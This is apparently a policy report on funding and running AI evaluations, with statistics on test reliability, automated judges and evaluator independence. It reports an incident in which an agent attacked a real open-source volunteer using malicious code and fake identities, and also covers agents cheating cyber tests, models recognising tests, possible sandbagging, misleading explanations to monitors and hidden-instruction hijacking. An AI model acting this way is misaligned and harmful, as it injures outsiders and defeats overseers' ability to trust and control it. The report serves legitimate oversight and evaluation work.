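The basic measurement is the difference between a system's performance on ordinary inputs and on inputs that an attacker has altered. If a classifier is right 95% of the time on clean photographs and 40% on altered ones, the attack has lowered its accuracy by 55 percentage points. A defence is useful if it narrows that gap without making the system much worse on clean photographs.

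The programme produced software and data rather than a ranking of products. Its Armory testbed runs attacks and defences under the same conditions. Researchers also extended IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of attacks and defences, and released more than 1,000 photographs of printed deceptive patterns in public places. The programme has ended, and its early results are now mainly of historical interest. The tools are still useful for testing camera and audio systems, but are of little use for testing an AI agent that reads email and runs commands.

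Tests of AI agents have to account for attackers who adapt. In January 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published a study of whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent built on an Anthropic model. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, while a new attack that testers had developed for that model succeeded in 81%. A report that used only the old attacks would have made the model look far safer than it was. The model is now out of date, but funders still need to pay for new attacks as well as repeated runs of old ones.

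AISI's two cyber ranges measure how far an AI agent can get in a simulated cyberattack. On the larger range, the agent must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 14 hours. The smaller range simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. In AISI's March 2026 study, a model released in August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, and one released in February 2026 completed an average of 9.8 with the same computing allowance.

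Counting steps gives more information than recording only whether the whole attack succeeded, since most of these models would have scored zero on that measure. But some steps are harder than others, so a model that completes 16 of them is not necessarily halfway to a successful attack. The newest model in the study is ten months old, and current models can probably do better.

### Turning legal duties into benchmarks

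A funder of trustworthiness tests often starts from a law or a list of principles rather than a feared event. COMPL-AI, a free set of tests released in October 2024, starts from the EU's AI Act. It groups the Act's aims under six principles, derives 18 technical requirements from them and matches these to 27 benchmarks. For example, under the Act, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, so COMPL-AI tests whether a model identifies itself as an AI when a user asks.

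The team tested 12 language models, including ones from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Alibaba. The models were weakest in areas such as robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. Those scores are now out of date, because every developer has since replaced the models. COMPL-AI had no official status when it appeared, so a high score did not show that a company was obeying the law.

COMPL-AI's translation of the law into benchmarks is its most useful part and the most open to dispute. Some requirements had no good benchmark, and an existing benchmark may cover only a small part of a legal duty. The AI Act also applies to how a company documents and supervises a system, which a regulator can't check by questioning the model. A regulator could still use COMPL-AI as a first draft and then decide which duties need better tests.

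Public money reached COMPL-AI indirectly. Its creators were INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia; ETH Zurich, a Swiss public university; and LatticeFlow AI, a private company. Bulgaria's government committed about €85 million to INSAIT over ten years. That money supports the whole institute, and there is no separate public figure for COMPL-AI. INSAIT has also accepted donations from technology companies, including Google DeepMind and Amazon Web Services. A long-term grant to an institute lets its researchers start a project like this without a new application, but it makes it harder for taxpayers to see what each tool cost.

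### Testing with people and checking paperwork

Some failures appear only when people use a system. NIST tried to measure them through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) set out a trial with three scenarios, in which an application had to discuss television programmes without giving away their plots, plan meals for people with particular needs, or give accurate travel advice.

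To test each application, evaluators sent it prepared prompts, some people tried to make it fail, and others used it for ordinary tasks. Human assessors then judged the conversations. This can reveal problems that a benchmark with an answer key would score as successes, such as correct travel advice that users misunderstand.

NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* describes a plan to hire contractors to build the interface, arrange the sessions with users and remove personal details from the logs. This kept the developer from choosing the users, but recruitment, privacy protection and human judging make such tests much more expensive per conversation than automated ones. The plan dates from June 2024 and used harmless scenarios to try out the method. A funder could reuse the design with a more serious task, such as advice about debt or medicine.

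A company's procedures also affect whether people can trust its system. Singapore's AI Verify covers these with process checks under 11 principles, including transparency, accountability and human oversight. A company might state that it tells users about the system's limits and cite the notice it shows them as evidence.

AI Verify's checks have no ranking or pass mark, and the company usually fills them in itself. An answer of "yes" shows that a document exists but not that anyone reads or follows it. The checks become more useful when an outside tester examines the documents and interviews staff. AI Verify was still available in November 2026.

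### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST launched a testbed programme called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. Kelley describes it as a programme for analysing the safety of AI models, but its first tests measure how well models perform technical tasks, such as reading scientific images. They do not measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

NIST's *AITE Overview* describes two ways to take part. Data providers supply a task and a dataset that outsiders can't obtain, and NIST tests leading models on it. Model providers submit a system and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST publishes the results and names each organisation that entered. It promises in its *FAQs* to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

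The three initial tests ask a model to interpret images:

| Test | Task | Items | Example model's score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Judge whether a chart shows two dots, one or none | 641 | 0.27 | 0.22 or 0.67 |
| Human genome | Judge whether software has identified genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Public safety | Judge whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

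A lower score is better on all three. The example model's scores come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, which listed no other system as of August 2026. The guessing scores were calculated from NIST's scoring rules.

The genome test score is the average of two error rates: how often the model accepts a wrong set of variants and how often it rejects a right one. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.50, because it would get every case of one kind wrong and every case of the other kind right. The example model did slightly worse than that.

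For quantum dots, the model gives a probability for each of the three possibilities, and NIST compares these with experts' labels. If the true answer is a single dot, a model that ignores the chart and always answers one third for each has squared errors of 4/9, 1/9 and 1/9, which average 0.22 and add up to 0.67. The example model's 0.27 is worse than this guessing if NIST averages the three errors, but much better if NIST adds them.

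The public safety test needs more explanation. In the specification for the test, NIST (2026) combines the share of emergencies that a model misses, *P*(miss), with the share of uneventful scenes in which it raises a false alarm, *P*(false alarm):

score = *P*(miss) + *β* × *P*(false alarm)

The weight *β* depends on the relative cost of the two errors and on how rare emergencies are. NIST makes a false alarm 20 times as costly as a miss and assumes that 1% of scenes show an emergency:

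*β* = 20 × (0.99 ÷ 0.01) = 1,980

With this weight, a single false alarm in 3,000 scenes would add at least 0.66 to the score. The example model could have scored 0.07 only if it raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the emergencies, which may be what happened. But it is odd for a public safety test to treat a false alarm as so much worse than a missed emergency when, according to the specification, a false alarm means that a dispatcher has to review some images. If NIST reversed the two costs by mistake, *β* should be about 5. NIST should explain its choice before companies compete on this score, because the two weights favour very different models.

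The specification also notes that the videos were scripted and mostly filmed from a distance, and that people watched them to label the events. A model that does well on acted scenes may do worse on real ones. NIST warns that scores on AITE's tasks may not carry over to new data.

AITE is still small. NIST (2026) plans four phases and hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests, but in the first phase it will accept very few new tests and models, and it will test models in the order they arrive. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period, so there has been little time for outside entries.

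Participation is voluntary. In material on its technology evaluations, NIST says it stays neutral by testing only what a system's owner submits. This protects NIST from accusations that it singles out companies, but it also lets developers that expect a poor result stay away. AISI and CAISI can test a released model without an invitation. AITE would give a fuller picture if NIST entered the leading open-weight models itself, which it could do without anyone's permission. Its road map includes open-source models among those it intends to evaluate.

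### Why evaluators keep test data secret

AITE and DualChem both rely on held-out data, because a model's score can be inflated if test questions were in its training data, even when the developer has not cheated. Suppose a model can really answer half of a benchmark's 600 questions, but 100 of them were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. It will get those 100 right and half of the other 500, so it will score 58% instead of 50%, and no one will be able to tell from the score alone that it is inflated.

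Even if a test is secret, a team that can enter it many times and see its score each time can keep changes that happen to raise the score without making the system better. TrojAI's testers guarded against this with two hidden sets of models. Teams saw their results on the first set during each round, and the testers used the second to check how well the detectors generalised. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that several teams also met the target on the second set, so they had not merely adapted to the first.

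A hidden test can also leak through use. Many leading models run only on their developers' computers, so an evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer could store them. Scale's claim that the models had never seen DualChem's questions is therefore strongest for the first round of testing. An evaluator can ask the developer to delete the questions but can't easily verify that it did. The evaluator could instead run the model on its own machines, but it would need the model's weights, which few developers agree to hand over.

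Because the test data are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. They can see the strange weight on false alarms from AITE's published scoring rules, but not whether people labelled the videos correctly or whether some frames are too blurred for anyone to judge. DualChem's questions have the same problem, and their correct answers depend more on expert opinion than the labels for a scripted video do.

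TrojAI's testers reduced this problem by publishing the hidden data after a round ended, so other researchers could examine the old models while the teams moved on to new ones. This works well when replacements are cheap, and TrojAI could produce them by training more models. Replacing 600 expert questions would be more expensive. At five hours per question and the $133 hourly rate used earlier for expert checking, it would cost about $400,000.

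Publishing old questions would also be unwise if the answers could help someone make a weapon. For tests like DualChem, a funder could instead pay a few outside specialists to examine a random sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and let them publish the percentage they consider wrong or ambiguous. If two specialists each spent an hour on every question in a sample of 100, the review would cost less than $30,000.

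## Checking that the tests are accurate and safe to run

A benchmark with a correct answer key can still produce a misleading score. It may contain too few tasks, or the automated judge may misread replies in some languages. A model may also have memorised the answers, or behave unusually well because it has recognised the test. Tests of AI agents also need a safety check, because an agent with internet access can harm people not involved in the test.

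### Getting the same result twice

A result is repeatable if a second team running the same test on the same model gets the same score, apart from differences that chance can explain. Small choices can prevent this. One team may word the instructions more clearly, allow more attempts or use a setting that makes the model's replies vary more. The developer may also change a model without changing its name.

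The international network of government AI institutes has run three joint testing exercises. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says they were meant to refine best practice in testing, so they are a better guide to how to test than to which models are safest. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it could answer questions about a supplied text without inventing anything. Llama suited a study of repeatability because its weights are public, so Meta could not change the model between the institutes' runs.

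Results for AI agents are harder to repeat because small differences build up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step task about 60% of the time. If a slightly different set-up lowers the rate for each step to 93%, the agent will finish only about 48% of the time.

The network turned to testing agents in its third exercise, in July 2025. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Running the same kind of test in several places is expensive, but it is the most direct way to check whether a result depends on who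 ran the test.

A funder can get a cheaper version of this check by requiring evaluators to save the exact model version, instructions, settings and logs, and paying another team to rerun 50 of the tasks. The rerun would reveal a large discrepancy, but not one of a few percentage points.

### How much of a score is chance

Suppose a model gives unsafe replies in 60 of 200 independent tasks, a failure rate of 30%. A different 200 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate. The usual formula for a 95% interval is:

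0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200) = 0.30 ± 0.064

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to about 36%. If evaluators drew many sets of 200 tasks and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The formula works only if the tasks really are independent. Suppose the 200 tasks are 40 scenarios, each in five wordings. A model that fails one wording will often fail the others, so the extra wordings add less information than new scenarios would. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of tasks:

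effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number of wordings per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a scenario. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 200 tasks give as much information as about 67 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 19% and 41%.

UK AISI's cyber test of July 2026 shows how runs can affect one another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took unauthorised action in nine of 43 runs (21%). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35%. But UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Because the runs were not independent, the uncertainty is larger than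 that interval.

Comparing models on the same tasks can reduce uncertainty. Suppose a second model fails 76 of the 200 tasks, or 38%. An evaluator who treats the two results as separate samples will find a difference of 8 points, give or take 9, so the first model might be no safer. But the evaluator can ignore the tasks that both models passed or both failed. If only the first model failed 12 tasks and only the second failed 28, the margin of error shrinks to about 6 points, and the first model looks safer. This calculation requires results for each task, which evaluators often leave out of published reports.

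UK AISI has released two free tools that help with these problems. Its *Updates on AISI's work* describes HiBayES, which accounts for groups of related tasks, and optstop, which keeps testing where a result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Such a stopping rule can save a lot of computing. Evaluators should choose it before they start, because stopping as soon as a score looks good makes the model appear better than it is.

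### Errors by automated judges

Adding more tasks to a test does not help if the judge marks the answers wrongly. The network's second exercise, in February 2025, compared automated judges with people. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes it as a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts concerned violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

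Even 6,000 prompts leave small samples when testers divide them this way. If the prompts were evenly spread, each language had about 600, or 120 for each subject. A failure rate of 30% on 120 prompts has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so a small gap between two languages on one subject could be due to chance.

The judge can add a larger error. Suppose it catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If the true failure rate is 30%, the judge will report:

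(0.30 × 0.90) + (0.70 × 0.10) = 34%

In another language the same judge might catch only 70% of the unsafe replies. It would then report:

(0.30 × 0.70) + (0.70 × 0.10) = 28%

The model is equally unsafe in both languages, but it looks six points safer in the one the judge understands less well. If the true rate in that language were 40%, the judge would report 34%, the same as in the first language, and the evaluator would miss a real difference.

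An evaluator who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct for it:

true rate = (reported rate − share of good replies wrongly flagged) ÷ (share of failures caught − share of good replies wrongly flagged)

For the second language, this gives (0.28 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 30%. To find the judge's error rates, people have to mark a sample of replies in each language. If they mark 200 replies and find 60 failures, the estimate that the judge catches 70% of failures has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The correction removes the bias, but this margin alone means the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from 25% to 38%.

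### Why Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili were hardest to judge

In the July 2025 exercise, automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, most likely because language models learn from far more text in English than in these languages. A judge's reliability in Hindi depends on how much Hindi its developer included in the training data, not on the language's hundreds of millions of speakers. Many speakers of all three languages also mix in English words, and Hindi and Telugu speakers often type in the Latin alphabet, which makes the text less familiar to the judge.

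A judge can also understand the words of a reply and still misjudge its safety. Some of the Kiswahili replies in the February exercise began with a disclaimer and then gave part of a harmful answer. A judge that handles English well may detect the harmful part in an English reply, but in Kiswahili it may mistake the disclaimer for a refusal and mark the whole reply safe.

Some of the disagreement between human and automated assessments may come from the human assessors. In their follow-up to the July exercise, the Singaporean and Korean institutes note that the two can differ because of "differing opinions on a task and its context" (Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026)). For example, an agent that sends a customer's address to a colleague may be doing its job or leaking private information, depending on the colleague's role.

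A funder can check whether the software judge or the task is at fault by paying two native speakers to mark the same replies separately. If the speakers agree with each other but not with the judge, the judge is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, the evaluator needs to write clearer marking instructions before concluding that the judge is at fault.

Evaluators should not report only how often the judge and the humans agree. If 2% of replies are unsafe, a judge that marks everything safe will agree with the humans 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

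*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

For the judge that never flags anything, both figures are 98% and *κ* is zero.

When failures are rare, many of the replies a judge flags can also be false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, a judge that catches 90% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones would flag 18 unsafe replies and 98 safe ones. The reported failure rate would be almost 12%, although the true rate is 2%. When failures are this rare, people should read every flagged reply and a sample of the others.

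### Memorised answers and shortcuts

To look for signs that a model trained on a test, an evaluator can write new questions of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the two sets. Suppose the model answers 70% of 200 published questions correctly but only 58% of 200 new ones. The gap is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so memory may have raised the first score. But the new questions may be harder. To check, the evaluator can give both sets to an older model that finished training before the published questions appeared. If the older model scores equally well on both, the new questions are probably no harder, and the newer model has probably seen the published ones.

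Some benchmark creators add a unique string of characters to their files to help detect whether a model has trained on them. If a model can complete the string, it almost certainly trained on text that contained it. A model that can't complete it may still have seen the questions somewhere else.

AI agents can also score well by taking a shortcut. For example, an agent that is supposed to break into a computer to get hidden text may instead find the text in a file the testers left in the wrong place. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can't detect this from a score alone, so someone has to read the logs. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record.

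A mistake in the test can also lower a score. In some runs of the July 2026 cyber test, AISI's staff had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the task without breaking the rules. A person should complete each task by the intended route before any model attempts it.

### The test that reached real people

The July test compared two simulated networks, and seven models made 122 attempts in all. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to measure the most the models could do. Both were common practice at the time.

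On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff then discovered that an agent running on Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

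UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took two in a single run. None of the agents broke out of the sandbox, which protected AISI's own systems, but AISI had left internet access open, so the sandbox did not protect anyone online.

AISI accepts part of the blame. It had considered internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not review that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and its monitoring found the traffic only afterwards. Ordinary computer security exposed the incident, and one volunteer's caution was the main thing that protected real people. This is a strong reason for public funders to pay for security staff as well as test designers.

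Anthropic had disclosed similar problems on 30 July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Anthropic's models gained access to real companies' systems, all during tests built by one outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up connected them to the open internet. AISI made a deliberate decision that turned out badly, while Anthropic and its partner wrongly thought a safeguard was working. A funder therefore needs to ask both what an agent may connect to and whether anyone has tested that the restrictions work.

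Finding past incidents is also difficult. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases. That search missed a group of records that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious. Few publicly funded evaluators could afford a search on that scale, so they have more reason to block and record outside connections from the start.

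### What AISI and Anthropic changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing about two months later. By then, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests while they run, and revised how it designs tests and their environments, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default for cyber tests.

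Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks while it added safeguards, as the radio station WDEZ reported. In response to the incidents, OpenAI called on the industry and third-party evaluators to improve standards for test environments.

AISI and Anthropic also investigated the model itself. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test with a simulated internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the volunteer was a real person or that the internet was real. When they asked Mythos 5 about the situation, it usually replied that an attack would harm a real person, but when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

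Three out of 25 is 12%, with an interval of about 4% to 30%, so the rate is very uncertain. Even so, a model's answers about what it should do are poor evidence of what it will do in a long task, and a written instruction does not guarantee that it will comply.

An agent's explanations can also mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating real people as part of a simulation. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project's owner was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor may accept reasons like these, and Anthropic found that one of its own monitors would probably have done so and missed its incident. Evaluators should therefore monitor what an agent connects to and sends, as well as its explanations.

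AISI concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected (UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026)). But a completely isolated test may underestimate a real attacker, who can download tools and look things up. AISI's answer is to allow some connections and block the rest. Evaluators can also store copies of common software inside the test network, which would meet much of the need that led AISI to open the internet.

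### When a model recognises the test

A simulated internet is safer than a real one, but a model may detect that it is fake. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox meant to hide who was running it. The agent named AISI and identified one of its staff.

A test can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is if the model recognises that it is being tested. The model may attack more readily than it would in real life because it treats its targets as simulated, or it may follow the rules more carefully than usual because its behaviour is being tested.

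Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both. They gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also searched the models' reasoning for statements that the results of their commands were fake.

| Model | Developer | Tried to attack an outsider | Stated that results were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
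| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model nearly always stated that its surroundings were fake, though the attacks still broke its instructions. The low figures for Anthropic's newer models look encouraging, but those models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low because the model often ran out of working memory before finishing.

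According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' improvement. AISI's caution is justified because its experiment can't separate the two explanations. A funder would need more realistic tests or evidence from models in ordinary use to settle the question, since more runs of the same test wouldn't.

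AISI recommends that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 made the same kind of statement when it attacked a real person. The rule doesn't address the opposite problem, a model that behaves well because it knows someone is watching.

### Which guidance would catch which failure

The network finished its first guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026. It covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, which settings and scoring rules make results comparable, how to bring out a model's full ability, and how to keep logs and fix faults. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that it builds on NIST AI 800-2, the US agency's guidance on testing language models with benchmarks. The two publications mainly help make scores accurate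 and comparable. None of the four subjects in the network's guidance is about keeping an agent away from outsiders.

In November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on that problem, *Securing AI testing environments*. It advises testers to work out how an agent could misuse its tools, limit its permissions, give it passwords that expire quickly and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards, as AISI came close to doing in July.

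In October, UK AISI addressed developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute argues that AI progress has overtaken several of the methods companies use to manage risk, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. A test just before release comes too late to catch harm from a model that staff have already been using inside the company. AISI does not intend its recommendations to be compulsory, although they may later contribute to formal standards.

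| Failure | Most relevant guidance | Would it catch the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams use different settings | NIST AI 800-2 and the network | Yes, if both teams record their settings |
| A weak set-up hides a model's ability | The network | Often, though a better set-up may always exist |
| The judge misses failures in one language | The network, on scoring | Only if people check the judge in that language |
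| A faulty task misleads the agent | The network, on logs and faults; AISI's new checks | Yes, if someone completes the task first |
| An agent attacks outsiders | AISI's changes; Australian guidance | It should block or stop most attempts |
| A model harms someone before its release | AISI's October guidance | Only if developers adopt it |
| A model behaves well because it recognises the test | AISI's follow-up investigation | No, but it shows how to look for signs |

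Few funders can pay for every check on every test. France's national institute for AI evaluation recommends first asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then starting with light tests and going deeper where they find something. Suppose a ministry will reject any chatbot that fails more than half the time. If a test puts the failure rate between 24% and 36%, the whole range is below the limit, and paying for more tasks would waste money. If the limit is 25%, the ministry needs more than 320 tasks to show that a measured rate of 30% is above it. Before paying for those tasks, it should have people check the judge's grading, because adding tasks won't correct a judge that turns a true rate of 30% into 34%.

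## Protecting the findings from the companies tested

Even when a funder pays for an accurate test, it may learn only what the developer allows. The developer of an unreleased model decides who may test it, what they learn about it, how long they have and sometimes what they may publish. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that leading developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and which results are released. Public funding changes who pays, but developers still control the rest.

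Developers can influence evaluators without threatening them, because an evaluator that hopes to test a company's next model has a reason not to embarrass it over the current one. Governments depend on the companies' goodwill too. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that, although several countries have AI institutes, AISI was the only government body outside the US that received Anthropic's Claude Mythos for safety testing. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons for limiting access, but a larger budget alone would not have gotten Canada's or Japan's institute access to the model.

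### What the testing agreements cover

AISI and CAISI get unreleased models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's instructions. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements allow testing before and after release, and related research. CAISI will also test models in classified settings and study versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

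These terms are valuable because ordinary customers can't obtain a model without safeguards. Testing in classified settings lets CAISI use secret knowledge about weapons, though outsiders will see less of the results.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's agreements mainly as joint research. Microsoft and NIST will develop shared datasets and methods for provoking unexpected behaviour in AI systems. Microsoft will work with AISI to study how to test high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations.

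Microsoft's announcement and the two press reports leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the institutes' independence:

- how long before release an institute gets a model
- whether it can examine the model's internal workings
- whether the developer can hold back a model it doesn't want tested
- who decides what the institute may publish

According to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute's voluntary work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards aims both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help the companies strengthen their systems. These aims are usually compatible, but if the institute reports a fault only to the company, the company can fix it without the public learning about it.

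*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers typically grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. A government could publish its own access agreements with the security details removed. Readers could then better tell whether an institute published nothing about a model because it had no access or because the developer objected.

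Laws can replace some of this goodwill. The EU's AI Office can already demand information and evaluate models itself. Draft rules would extend its access to every level that a company gives its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter regulation. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risk. However, legal powers only help a regulator that has enough skilled staff to use them.

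### Too little information and too little time

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. It warned that its method was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have done badly on purpose without METR noticing. METR also reported that it had limited information about the model. Details of how OpenAI had trained the model might have helped METR detect sandbagging. More test questions would not have solved the problem, because a model that hides an ability can hide it every time.

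Deadlines are the other common complaint. Kalkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which evaluators described "razor-thin" schedules. In the agent test costed earlier, reading the logs from 600 runs at ten minutes each would take one person 100 hours, or more than 13 working days. If the developer allows one week, the evaluator needs three people just to read the logs, and they can't start until the runs have finished.

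Evaluators with a short deadline will usually read fewer logs and spend less time finding the set-up in which the model performs best. Both shortcuts can cause them to miss a dangerous ability, so short deadlines tend to make a model look safer than it is.

Much of this evidence comes from evaluators, who have an interest in getting more access. METR's warning is more convincing than a general complaint because it concerned a particular model and weakened METR's own result. Public funders could make such warnings routine by requiring every report to state when testing began and ended and what the evaluator asked for but did not get.

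### Free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Biosecurity Lab, the threat-detection laboratory in Britain's October 2026 funding package, is a non-profit that will also work on vaccines and treatments. It has £100 million of public money. According to the Cabinet Office, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

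The lab's announced purpose is biodefence, and the Cabinet Office doesn't mention testing the donors' models. The gift still matters for evaluation, because the lab's biologists and AI specialists are obvious people for ministers to ask whether a model could help someone make a weapon. If the model is from OpenAI or Anthropic, ministers will be consulting an organisation that received up to two-thirds of its announced support from those two companies.

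The lab could also come to depend on the credits. The Cabinet Office gives no period for either contribution, but if the lab spread both evenly over five years, it would have £20 million of public money and £40 million of company support each year. When the credits ran out, it would need to triple its cash budget to keep working at the same level, unless prices had fallen. By then, its staff would have built their software around the donors' models.

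There are good reasons to accept the gift. Biologists working on defence ask questions that ordinary safeguards often block, so access to less restricted models may be worth more to them than the credits. The companies also help create the risk, so it is reasonable to expect them to contribute to the defence. Their help leaves more public money for salaries and laboratory equipment.

An evaluator has much less reason to accept free access or tokens from the companies it tests, because running the model is usually a small part of a new test's cost and a public funder could easily pay for it. Some evaluators still accept them. METR discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided it with access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

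If the British government wants the lab's advice on the donors' models, it should settle these terms before the lab starts work:

- The companies can't withdraw the credits during a fixed period, whatever the lab finds.
- They have no right to approve its publications or to read its queries for their own purposes.
- The lab pays with public money for any test of a donor's model, or leaves the test to AISI.
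- The government publishes the agreements and keeps enough cash in reserve to replace the credits for a year.

The first of these matters most, because the lab would have no reason to fear losing the credits over an awkward finding. Under the five-year assumption, the last term would require a reserve of about £40 million at list prices, or 40% of the public money. That is probably too much, so the government could limit the reserve to the work it most needs to protect.

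### AEF-1 as a checklist

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for independent testing called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions on access, resources, conflicts of interest, freedom of analysis and openness about method. Forum members, including METR and SecureBio, helped write it, so evaluators are setting the rules for their own work.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will use, and another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was too limited, it says so in its report. It accepts no payment that depends on the results. Developers can read a report before publication and point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. When SecureBio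 removes something, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions.

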